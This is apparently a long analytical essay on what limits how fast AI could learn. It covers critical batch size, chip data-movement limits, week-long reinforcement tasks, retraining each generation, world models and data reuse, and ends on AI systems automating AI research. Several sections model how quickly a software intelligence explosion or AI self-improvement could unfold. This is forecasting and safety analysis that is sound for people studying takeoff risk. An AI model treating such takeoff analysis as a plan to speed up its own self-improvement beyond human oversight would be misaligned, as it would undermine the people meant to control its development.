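McCandlish and colleagues admit that their derivation rests on "many unfounded assumptions", including a simplified picture of how the loss changes near the current weights. They tested it by training networks at many batch sizes, adjusting the size of the weight changes separately for each. They recorded how many updates and examples each run took to reach set levels of performance. The curve fitted most of the results well.

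### From handwritten digits to Dota 2

The critical batch size varied enormously between tasks.

| Task | Unit | Critical size early in training | Average over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | image | 20 | 200 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | image | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| Predicting text (Billion Word) | token | 700 | 100,000 |
| Seven Atari games | frame | 100–1,000 | 400–8,000 |
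| Dota 2, one against one | frame | 50,000 | 3 million |
| Dota 2, five against five | frame | not measured | over 8 million (estimate) |

Dota 2 is a battle game between teams of heroes. McCandlish and colleagues did not have the resources to measure the five-player version, so they report the batch size that OpenAI's Dota team was using and treat it as a lower bound.

Harder tasks tend to have a larger critical size because their examples differ more from one another, which makes the gradient noisier. The critical size also grows during training. As the network improves, the gradient shrinks while the noise stays about the same, so estimating the gradient's direction takes more examples.

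The noise scale for Dota was roughly a thousand times larger than for Atari, but training a Dota player took far fewer than a thousand times as many updates. McCandlish and colleagues suggest that much of the extra computation needed for more powerful models may therefore run in parallel. This supports the writers who judge AI by calendar time, since a harder skill may need vastly more examples without taking vastly longer to learn. However, the frame counts exaggerate the difference between games and images, because neighbouring frames of a game are nearly identical.

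### Language models

Larger language models usually also train on more text, so it was unclear whether model size or the amount of text raised the critical batch size. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, varied the two separately, using models of 85 million to 1.2 billion weights. The critical batch size grew with the amount of text and hardly at all with model size. They defined it more strictly than McCandlish and colleagues did, as the batch size at which a run needs 20 per cent more updates than it would with perfect sharing.

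Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, returned to the original definition and found that the 2018 curve fits language models fairly well. In their measurements, the critical size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training text. The minimum number of updates, which is the amount of text divided by the critical size, therefore grows the same way, so a hundred times as much text takes only about ten times as many updates. If the same law applied to a learner that needed a hundredth as much text, it would reduce the number of updates only to about a tenth.

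The square root may not hold for very long runs. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how the critical size changes during the training of two OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. From saved checkpoints, they continued training with different batch sizes for two billion tokens each, and took the critical size to be the largest batch that left the loss no more than 0.01 worse. It started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 17 million tokens. If it stays level however long training lasts, each further doubling of the text will double the number of updates.

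For now, the disagreement makes a modest difference. Training on 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta reports for Llama 3.1, takes about 900,000 updates with batches of 17 million tokens. Zhang and colleagues' law, extrapolated far beyond the runs it was fitted to, would allow batches of about 36 million tokens and so about 420,000 updates. With a hundred times more text, the gap would grow from a factor of two to about 20.

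Merrill and colleagues also found that the noise scale underestimates the critical size of these models by several orders of magnitude, so developers cannot rely on it to estimate that size. The researchers did save time by using their own measurements. They started a run with small batches and doubled the batch size twice as the critical size grew, and the model reached a slightly better loss with 43 per cent fewer updates.

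Better training methods may also raise the limit. *Power Lines* converts Zhang and colleagues' law into tokens, which gives a critical batch size of about 1.2 million tokens when training on 10.4 billion tokens of text. But *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) uses a different optimisation method and reports almost no loss of quality with batches of two million tokens on the same amount of text. *Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size* (Shuai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested much larger batches, of up to 32 million tokens, which allowed only about 3,000 updates on a training set of 100 billion tokens. With the largest batches, the models learned more per update but less per token.

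Training on more data is sometimes the quickest way to reach a given level of performance. Bergsma and colleagues trained a model with 266 million weights on about 21 billion tokens and one with 610 million weights on about 12 billion, both with large batches. The smaller model took less time and less computation. Each of its updates was quicker, and training on more tokens allowed it to use larger batches.

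### Moving data between chips

Once increasing the batch size stops helping, a developer can still speed up each update by splitting the network across chips. But the chips have to exchange results, and the layers must run one after another because each takes the previous layer's output as its input.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, calculated how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) a training run could use if it had to finish within three months. They found that with 2024 technology, chips would spend much more of their time waiting for data in runs above about 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the largest run at the time. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 300 multiplications for every byte it fetches from its main memory. When a developer divides the work among more chips, each piece involves less arithmetic per byte, so the chips sit idle more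 often. Faster connections already on sale could raise this threshold to about 10³⁰ FLOP.

Beyond about 10³¹ FLOP, no number of chips would help. Multiplying two large matrices takes at least about nine microseconds, including the time to send the result on. A network with 100 blocks of layers needs 400 of these multiplications in sequence per update, so each update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. In 2024 training runs, a single multiplication took a chip a millisecond or more, so delays of a few microseconds hardly mattered.

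Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think better connections could make runs at most a hundred times larger. Further gains would have to come from larger batches or from networks with fewer, wider layers. Their main estimate cautiously assumes that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of computation, while an earlier study found something closer to the cube root. Bergsma and colleagues' result falls between the two. If model and data grow together, data grows with the square root of computation, so the critical batch size grows with the fourth root.

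### When each task takes a week

So far, the chips have always had examples to work on. In reinforcement learning, however, the examples are the learner's own attempts at a task, and some tasks take a long time to attempt. If the learner has to finish its current attempts before it can update, then

T ≥ Smin × d

where d is the length of one attempt. As an illustration, take a learner that needs at least 1,000 updates.

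| Length of each task | Least time for 1,000 updates |
|---|---|
| 4 seconds, like AlphaZero's games | 67 minutes |
| 1 hour | 6 weeks |
| 1 day | 2.7 years |
| 1 week | 19 years |

The number of copies does not appear in this formula. At the critical batch size, the learner would need 2,000 updates, which would take 38 years if each update required a week-long task. Ten times as many copies would reduce this to 21 years, but even a million times as many could not reduce it below 19 years.

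For long tasks, the number of rounds can therefore matter more than the number of samples. Suppose one learner needs 10,000 week-long attempts but can learn from 1,000 of them at a time, so it finishes in ten weeks. Another needs only 100 attempts, but each has to build on the last, so it takes almost two years. The second learner is a hundred times more sample-efficient but takes ten times as long. A better learning method speeds up such work only if it reduces the number of rounds or if the developer can run only a few attempts at once.

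Real training programs can update without waiting for games to finish. If AlphaZero had waited for a four-second game before each of its 300,000 updates, it would have taken two weeks to surpass Stockfish instead of four hours. It instead made about 22 updates a second during play, so the network that started a game was some 86 updates out of date by the end. OpenAI's Dota program also updated during games.

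The same method could help with week-long tasks. If a developer started new attempts every hour and updated the learner every hour as older ones finished, 1,000 updates would take six weeks, plus a week's wait for the first results. But each result would come from a version of the learner 168 updates old. That delay would be about a sixth of the entire training, whereas AlphaZero's delay of 86 updates was about 1/8,000 of its training. Much of the feedback would therefore concern mistakes the learner no longer made.

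A learner can also use feedback that arrives before the task ends. In McCandlish and colleagues' Atari experiments, the program played five steps, updated and played five more, relying on its own forecast of how the game would continue. If a week-long task gave useful feedback every hour, 1,000 updates would again take about six weeks. Early feedback is useful only to the extent that it predicts the final result. A programmer's automatic tests often do, but a restaurant's first-week crowds may not, because people may be coming only because it is new.

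Another option is to learn several times from the same experience. If every week of attempts supported four updates instead of one, the 19 years would become less than five. Each additional update helps less, because the old attempts record the results of choices the improved learner would no longer make. Practice in a learned simulator, or world model, could also replace some real attempts. In-context learning lets a model adjust during a task without any update.

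The figure of 19 years therefore applies in full only where the result comes at the very end, nothing earlier predicts it, and each round depends on the last, so it is not a forecast for any particular job. Drug trials come closer to meeting these conditions than most office work does.

### Retraining each new generation

A software intelligence explosion could not accelerate for long if every generation of AI took the same time to train. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) put the length of a frontier training run at about three months in March 2025, and the time between frontier models at one to two years.

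Forethought answers that companies can use some of their progress to shorten training. If an improvement halves the computation a model needs, a company can train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time. Forethought's central estimate is that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, used entirely to halve training time. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace takes about 20 per cent longer. Retraining slows the most explosive scenarios most, because if one doubling of efficiency were otherwise enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the number to two.

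A separate simulation gave much longer delays. It starts with an AI that took 100 days and 10²⁹ FLOP to train, at a time when software is already improving about ten times faster than in 2025. Half the training hardware then goes to research and half to continual retraining. Software in the simulation eventually improves without limit, and Forethought treats that point as the end of the explosion, though real progress would reach some limit earlier.

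| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months if the first run took 30 days | Months if the first run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The difference between 20 per cent and a threefold delay comes mainly from different assumptions about how suddenly the explosion begins. The simpler calculation assumes that companies have been shortening their training runs as progress speeds up, whereas the simulation assumes that AI takes over the research while runs still last 100 days. Both leave out improvements that need no retraining from scratch, such as better tools or more efficient ways of running a finished model. The simpler calculation also assumes that companies alternate between research and training, although they can do both at once.

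Forethought's later model, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, reaches the same main conclusions in a version where some software progress goes into faster training. It finds that fitting 30 years of progress into one year would take either a 10³⁰-fold gain in efficiency or a major new paradigm. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* cites past algorithmic improvements, which repeatedly made training runs and experiments more efficient, as evidence that training can keep getting faster.

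All this assumes that a company can divide the training among enough chips, and Forethought warns that retraining could otherwise cause much more delay. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula gives a rough idea of how far this can go. The largest run that fits within a limit grows with the square of the time allowed, so the shortest time for a run grows with the square root of its size. Applied to Forethought's starting point, and to a later model that needs a hundred times less computation, the formula gives these times:

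| Size of the run | Shortest efficient run, ordinary connections | Shortest efficient run, fastest connections of 2024 | Shortest possible run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 9 months | 4 weeks | 9 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 4 weeks | 3 days | 1 day |

The times could be wrong by a factor of three to ten, because Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider their size estimates uncertain by one or two orders of magnitude. Still, the times suggest that with good connections between processors, companies could cut training from months to days before data movement prevented further cuts. This limit would seriously hinder an explosion lasting a week but would matter little to one lasting a year.

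Long tasks could be a bigger obstacle, because Forethought's calculations include computation but not the length of the tasks a model practises. If every generation had to go through 100 rounds of week-long attempts, each would need almost two years, however efficient its software. Companies could avoid much of that by training each new model on records of its predecessors' attempts, as they already train every new model on the same human writing. The new model would then need fresh attempts mainly for what it could not learn from the records.

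## Whether computation can stand in for real experience

When every attempt at a task takes a week, a developer wants the AI to learn as much as possible from each one. The main ways to do this are to train on the same data repeatedly, let the AI practise in a world model, and use a larger model. All three use extra computation to reduce the number of *real samples* needed, meaning samples from the actual environment rather than from a simulator the learner has built.

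If a learner first collects its real samples and then practises in its simulator, its calendar time is

T ≈ (Nr × dr / Pr) + (Ni × di / Pi)

where r stands for real samples and i for imagined ones. Suppose a learner needs 10,000 week-long attempts and can make 100 at a time. Without a simulator, it takes 100 weeks. If 1,000 real attempts were enough to build a good simulator and the rest of the practice took two weeks on chips, it would take only twelve. For AlphaZero, the same exchange would have saved little, because its games took four seconds each and thousands ran at once.

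### Two hours of Atari

Atari 100k is the standard test of learning from little experience. According to *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024), a program gets 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 Atari games, while programs without this limit usually train for 50 million actions.

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the strongest results. Its program receives only the screen image and has to learn what its actions do, whereas AlphaZero was given the rules of chess. One network turns the screen into a short list of numbers. Another takes that list and a possible action and predicts the next list and the points scored. Others suggest actions and forecast future points. Before each action, the program runs 16 simulations of what might follow, using only its own predictions.

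The program also reuses old experience. When it trains on a stored moment, it searches again from that moment with its current networks, so it learns from what it would do now as well as from what it did then. It makes about one update per action, and each update uses 256 stored moments, so each real moment gets used about 256 times. If every use includes a new search of 16 simulations, 100,000 real actions lead to about 400 million imagined ones.

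The repeated searches help a great deal in some games. In *Asterix*, the program scored 61,810 points with them, and 26,023 when the researchers instead made it judge old moments by the points it had scored soon afterwards.

Wang and colleagues report scores on a scale where random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1. The program's mean over the 26 games is 2.43 and its median is 1.29. It beats the human score in 15 games, but the results are very uneven:

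| Game | Human score | EfficientZero V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 30.5 | 400 |
| Demon Attack | 1,971 | 22,774 |
| Asterix | 8,503 | 61,810 |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,974 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 100 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 0 |

A few games raise the program's mean score considerably. Without its five best games, the mean falls to about 1.1, by the published scores. The LessWrong post on sample efficiency points out that the program does well mostly in games that reward quick reactions and give points often, and badly in games that require long exploration before giving any points. More imagined practice is unlikely to help in those games, because the program can hardly learn from a world model how to reach a reward it has never found.

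### How long the computation takes

Wang and colleagues report that training took 2.7 hours per 100,000 steps on eight graphics cards, but for a simulated running figure, not for Atari. The best guide to training time on Atari is the original EfficientZero. According to *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), it beat the human score in 14 of the 26 games, and its average results were comparable to those of DQN, an early deep-learning program that used 500 times as much play. Training took seven hours per game on four graphics cards. *EfficientZero Remastered*, an independent replication, needed one to two days on a single A100, a faster chip.

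Several other programs have learned from the same two hours of play, in very different amounts of time:

| Program | Practises in a world model | Time per game | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | yes | 500 hours | one P100 |
| IRIS | yes | 84 hours | one A100 |
| TWM | yes | 23 hours | one P100 |
| SPR | no | 4.6 hours | one P100 |
| SGF | yes | 1.5 hours | one A100 |

The times for SimPLe, TWM and SPR come from *Transformer-based World Models Are Happy With 100k Interactions* (2023), the time for IRIS from *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022) and the time for SGF from *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025). If an A100 is four times as fast as a P100, as *Simple, Good, Fast* assumes, SimPLe still took about 80 times as long as SGF. The programs reached different scores, so the comparison does not isolate speed. But it shows that the amount of real play is a poor predictor of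 calendar time when computation takes up most of that time.

Learning from few samples can be slower overall. *SpeedyZero*, a project to speed up EfficientZero, notes that programs with learned models often take much longer to train than programs without them. Real Atari play can be collected quickly because the games are software and can run in many copies at once. If each game instead existed only as a single machine that ran at normal speed, 50 million actions would take 39 days. A program that needed two hours of play and a day of computation would then finish more than a month earlier.

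### Diamonds from recordings

Minecraft is a harder test than Atari games because its world is far larger. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to dig up stone for a better one, and then smelt iron for the pickaxe that can break diamond ore. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

Earlier programs learned this by playing. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every run of DreamerV3 found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, although it used simplified controls for making tools. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned without playing. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players, including their key presses and mouse movements.

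Dreamer 4 first learns to predict the next picture from the previous pictures and the player's actions. It then learns to imitate what players did on 20 tasks, such as mining iron, and to predict when a task has succeeded. Finally, it practises in imagination, playing on from a recorded moment inside its own predictions. This training makes it more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than expected, while keeping it from straying far from what the players did.

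The researchers tested each program in 1,000 new worlds for up to an hour. The table gives the percentage of attempts that reached each goal.

| Training | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating 270,000 hours of web video (OpenAI's VPT) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitating the relevant parts of the recordings | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Learning a world model, then imitating | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0 |
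| The same, followed by practice in imagination | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 got a diamond in only seven attempts in a thousand, so it is far from matching an experienced player. But it got further than VPT while using about a hundredth as much recorded play. Much of the improvement came before any imagined practice, since learning to predict the game had already raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 0.6 to 16.9 per cent. The researchers also helped with planning by giving Dreamer 4 the tasks in the right order.

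People tried 16 tasks inside its world model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier model. But the model's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and the items a player is carrying sometimes change for no reason.

When Hafner and colleagues kept the log of players' actions for only 100 hours of the recordings and used the rest as plain video, the model still learned most of what it could have learned about the effects of actions from the full log. It could also predict these effects fairly well in two parts of the game where it had seen only video. If this works outside games, developers could train on the vast amount of existing video and would need recorded actions for only a small part of it.

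Hafner and colleagues used between 256 and 1,024 of Google's TPU chips but don't give a total training time, so it is unclear whether Dreamer 4 also learned quickly. The 2,541 hours of recordings could have taken less than a week to produce with 100 people playing full-time.

### Whether imagined games count

In a comment under the LessWrong post, Byrnes objected to leaving imagined experience out of the count. He wrote that if AlphaZero had needed only 100 games on a real board to learn the rules and had simulated the other 40 million internally, that would be interesting, but he would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. He added that a person playing chess in his head pays little attention to his surroundings, so in people imagined experience replaces sensory experience rather than adding to the total.

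The numbers support Byrnes. *Simple, Good, Fast* reports that SGF and DreamerV3 each use 1.5 billion imagined steps on Atari 100k, or 15,000 for every real one. That is more than three years of continuous imagined play after two hours of real play, which no person does. It is also 30 times the 50 million actions that ordinary Atari programs use. If imagined steps count as experience, as Byrnes counts them, these programs need more experience than the ones they are supposed to improve on.

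One commenter suggested that people might run many fast simulations unconsciously. Byrnes did not find this plausible, but if it were true, nobody would know how much experience a person uses either.

Byrnes accepted that these methods are useful when a developer has plenty of computation and little data, which is also the case that matters for takeoff. SGF completed its three years of imagined play in an hour and a half on one chip. To predict calendar time, it therefore makes sense to count real and imagined steps separately, as in the formula above, because they take such different amounts of time. Both kinds should count when judging whether AI learns as well as the brain does.

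Practice in a learned simulator can also shorten the minimum time set by steps that must happen one after another, because simulating a week can take less than a week. But the simulator can only draw on the real samples it learned from. A model of how patients respond to drugs would be wrong wherever its data were missing or misleading, and practising in it longer would not correct the errors.

Byrnes also doubted how far the idea extends beyond games. If known methods could use general experience to learn new skills as people do, he argued, a developer could give an AI 18 years' worth of virtual worlds, videos and books, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. He thought someone would have done this already, since it would be much easier than how companies now build self-driving cars. The LessWrong poster replied that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 might learn to drive as well as a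 person from about two years of varied real driving, and put the chance at 60 per cent. Even if that optimistic guess is right, the model would need hundreds of times more driving than a teenager.

### Getting more out of the same text

For language models, a real sample is a piece of text that a person wrote. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year web text grows by about 3 per cent while the computation used for pretraining quadruples. They therefore asked how well a model could learn from a fixed amount of text if computation were unlimited.

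The experiments began with 200 million tokens and the usual methods. Training on the same text repeatedly helped at first, but after too many passes the models did worse on new text because of overfitting, which means learning accidental details of the training examples that do not hold elsewhere. Making the model larger had the same effect, and one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

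Most of the remedy was a stronger penalty on large weights, which is also the purpose of the third term in AlphaZero's training formula. The penalty worked best at about 30 times its usual strength. At that strength, larger models kept improving, and the largest did as well as the usual method would have done with 2.09 times as much text.

Kim and colleagues then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. The models differed only in their random starting weights and the order in which they read the text, but each seems to learn somewhat different patterns. Together, five models with 1.4 billion weights each did as well as the usual method would with 3.75 times as much text. Kim and colleagues extrapolate that this factor would rise to 5.17 with infinitely many models of infinite size.

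These gains take about 11,000 times as much computation as a single pass with the model size usually recommended for so little text, assuming each of the five models makes 16 passes, as the researchers' tuning rule implies. The calendar time grows much less, because the five models can train side by side. Running the finished group also takes a lot of computation, but the researchers trained one small model on the output of eight models and kept 83 per cent of the improvement.

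The experiments used at most 1.6 billion tokens, while Llama 3.1 trained on nearly 10,000 times as many. Kim and colleagues' extrapolation suggests that the advantage stays about the same at larger scales, but runs this small can't confirm that.

They also report a much larger gain from training an existing model further on mathematics. A group of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens beat a single model trained on 73 billion, which they count as a 17.5-fold saving in data. However, the group used smaller batches, while the single model used the original settings. Smaller batches alone raised the average score after training on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent, so some of the saving comes from better settings rather than from reusing the text.

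Another way to reuse text is to have a model write variations on it. The LessWrong post describes *synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, a method that Yang and colleagues published in 2025. They pair documents on similar subjects, then train a model to write the second document of each pair when given the first. That model writes new documents based on the whole collection, and the final model trains on the old and new documents together. With up to a trillion tokens of training, this achieved up to about 60 per cent of the improvement that came from having 20 times as much original text. The method helps the model learn what different documents have in common, which it may not learn from training on one document at a time, but it adds no facts from outside the collection.

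Extra practice does not always increase total computation. According to the same post, Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on 160 million tokens of computer-generated patterns based on simple hidden rules. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one trained from scratch. The patterns contained no words, so the model probably learned a general habit of working out rules from examples.

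### How much a larger model can save

Larger models usually learn more from each token. The *Chinchilla* scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, makes it possible to calculate how much this can save. It predicts a language model's loss, L, from its number of weights, W, and the number of tokens it trains on, D:

L = E + A / W^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The second term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the loss from limited text. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

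The computation for training is proportional to W × D. A model is *compute-optimal* if no other division of the same computation between size and text would give a lower loss. At that point, increasing either W or D by 1 per cent lowers the loss by the same amount, so

α × A / W^α = β × B / D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times as large as the data term. Now make the model infinitely large, so that the size term disappears. The data term can grow to 1 + β/α times its old value before the loss returns to where it was. The amount of text can then shrink by a factor of

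(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = (1 + 0.28/0.34)^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected the original fit, but the result does not depend much on the exact exponents. With α at 0.34, any β between 0.25 and 0.37 gives a factor between seven and nine.

A finite increase in size saves less:

| Size of the model | Reduction in text | Total computation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times larger | 3.7-fold | 2.7 times as much |
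| 20 times larger | 4.5-fold | 4.4 times as much |
| 100 times larger | 6-fold | 17 times as much |
| Infinitely large | 8.5-fold | infinite |

Patel uses this limit, which he rounds to ten, to argue against the idea that people learn from less data because their brains are larger. He estimates that a frontier model has about five trillion weights. If each of the brain's 100 trillion connections corresponds to one weight, the brain is 20 times larger. By the scaling law, that difference in size would reduce the text needed about 4.5-fold, but Patel puts the human advantage between a thousandfold and a millionfold.

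His limit assumes that the model starts out compute-optimal. Companies often train smaller models on far more text than that, because a small model is cheaper to run. More of such a model's loss comes from its small size, so making it larger could reduce the text it needs by more. If the size term is twice the data term, an infinitely large model needs about 50 times less text for the same loss, which is a considerable reduction but well short of a thousandfold.

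### Whether the law applies to brains

The scaling law describes language models that learned mostly by reading each piece of text once, and it doesn't predict how a different learner would behave. For example, when Kim and colleagues controlled the weights more strongly, the loss fell differently as models grew. They fitted an exponent of 1.02 for model size, compared with 0.34 in the Chinchilla law, and averaging several models lowered the loss further than increasing the size of one could. If their largest extrapolated saving, a factor of 5.17, multiplied fully with the factor of 8.5 from model size, the total would be about 44. The real total is probably smaller, because their comparison already allowed the usual method to use a larger model.

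The comparison between brain connections and model weights is also uncertain. The LessWrong post cites a study in which closely imitating a single brain cell took an artificial network of five to eight layers, which suggests that the brain could have more capacity than its number of connections implies. Byrnes replies that much of what happens in a cell may do nothing useful for thinking. A brain also learns continually, chooses many of its own experiences and does not learn mainly by predicting text, so there is no obvious way to place it on the Chinchilla curve.

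Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. That is probably right, but a different curve does not have to mean a much better learning algorithm. Useful priors and sensory data could explain part of the difference. In *More learning, less data*, the machine-learning researcher Albert Gu reasonably leaves open whether the cause is a better algorithm, objective, network design or some combination of these.

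The LessWrong post gives size a larger role than Patel does. It argues that evolving a huge brain and training it on relatively little experience made sense, because a person has only one lifetime of data. It adds that driving may be especially hard for AI because the network has to fit on a computer in the car. Tesla's current onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion weights, several thousand times fewer than the brain's connections. A small network may need many more miles of practice to drive as well as a larger one, and the extra practice may not fully make up for its size.

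The law shows that making today's models larger will not by itself let them learn from as little text as people do. It leaves open how much less text a new method could need, and how soon someone might find one.

The effects of the three approaches differ as follows:

| Approach | Real samples | Computation | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing data | About two to four times fewer in Kim and colleagues' tests from scratch | Up to thousands of times more for the same text | Shorter only if collecting new data would take longer than the extra training |
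| Practising in a world model | Up to 500 times fewer on Atari | Far more for each real sample | Much shorter if real attempts are slow, often longer if they are quick |
| Using a larger model | At most about 8.5 times fewer from a compute-optimal start | More in total, and without limit as the model grows | Shorter if data is slow to collect or enough chips can share the larger model |

### Walking and handling objects

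In robotics, how far computation can replace real experience depends heavily on having a good simulator. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues taught a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes of training, and on uneven ground in 20 minutes. They simulated thousands of copies of the robot on a single graphics chip, then transferred the result to a real robot. The training took a very large number of steps, but almost all of them were simulated.

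Walking suits this method because engineers know the robot's shape and weight and can calculate fairly well what happens when a foot touches the ground. Small errors matter less if the robot was trained with many slightly different surfaces and weights. The controller can then keep the robot balanced on a floor that doesn't exactly match any in its training.

Handling objects is harder to simulate. A kitchen contains wet plates, soft fruit, cloth, and packets that bend or tear, and a slight error in the simulated friction can determine whether a cup slips. Wang and colleagues mention a controller that needed nearly 100 million interactions to learn to turn objects of many shapes using a camera. A single robot performing ten interactions a second would need almost four months to complete that many. They also note that simulators for everyday housework can be difficult to build.

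Developers therefore still collect many demonstrations from people who steer real robots, which they can only record in real time. A thousand operators working 2,000 hours a year would need six months to record a million hours, and even the millions that Patel mentions have not been enough. If a learner needed a hundredth as many demonstrations, the same operators could record them in two days, or ten operators could record them in six months.

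Learned world models might reduce the need for demonstrations. Hafner and colleagues trained the Dreamer 4 world model on 180 hours of robot recordings, including failed attempts. People could then steer an imagined robot arm to pick up objects, turn over a bowl or move a towel, and the model predicted the results in real time. The researchers presented this as a step towards using the method on real-world video, but did not report training a robot in the model and testing it on real objects.

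Such a test would show whether imagined practice helps robots handle objects as much as conventional simulation helps them walk. A robot that had practised only in imagination would need real trials to reveal where the model was wrong about grip or weight. If a few hours of trials were enough to correct the model, computation could replace most of the demonstrations. But if every new kind of object required thousands of hours, developers would still have to wait for robots to complete the trials.

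## Whether data for AI research and ordinary jobs can be gathered quickly

Robots can practise on real objects only as fast as the objects move. AI research happens mostly inside computers, so its data should be quicker to collect. Davidson's route to efficient learners depends on collecting this data quickly.

### Experiments as samples

In AI research, a sample is usually an experiment. A researcher trains one model with a change to how it learns and one without, then compares them. This may take a few hours with small models, but a full-scale training run takes about three months. If a learner needed 1,000 experiments, each building on the last, it would take about four months with three-hour experiments and 250 years with three-month ones. Laboratories therefore experiment a great deal before they commit to a final run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff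 and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments.

Some of this work suits reinforcement learning because a computer can score it, as with Greenblatt's small training exercises. A computer can check, for example, whether a program passes its tests or whether an AI has reproduced a published result. In a test called CORE-Bench, an AI is given the code and data behind a paper and must rerun everything. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the scale fifteen months later.

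Deciding what to try is much harder to learn this way. Published papers mostly describe ideas that worked, while the abandoned ideas, and the reasons for abandoning them, stay in private notes and conversations. Even a complete record would show only the results of the choices people made, not what the alternatives would have led to. Big choices are also rare. A company with 1,000 researchers who each pick four projects a year gets 4,000 examples a year, about as many as a model might produce by repeatedly attempting a few programming problems.

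AI laboratories do have an advantage in automating AI research, because it is their own work. In his article for Forethought, Davidson points out that they can watch where an AI goes wrong in real research, build tests for that weakness, and have AIs think at length to write better demonstrations. Human experts can help as long as they know something the AIs don't. Researchers can also run more experiments without gathering more text, because they can use the same training data in each one.

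AI's research judgement seems to be improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the researcher's. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. It is unclear whether "matched" means the same choice or an equally good one. But choosing the next step in a session is a much smaller decision than choosing which project to spend six months on.

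### How much research AI did in 2026

Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses a scale from Epoch that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. "Leading" is AL4, where Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it fully alone.

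This percentage describes how Anthropic divides the work between Claude and people, and the gain in speed could be much smaller than the percentage suggests. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic found AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed. In July, Anthropic had written that its model Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers.

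These are Anthropic's estimates of its own work. Mint reports that the 26 per cent comes from internal records such as Slack messages. The nonprofit METR, which measures AI abilities, had already criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report, which covered older models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic's report overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a lot before AI automated all of it. Outsiders may soon be able to check more of this, because Anthropic plans to give embedded evaluators about the same access as its employees, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

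In September, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. A task is much easier for AI once someone has defined it well, so these reports are little evidence of how AI does on tasks that nobody has defined well.

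### Two questions with no marking scheme

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, a further budget for chips, and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded its work.

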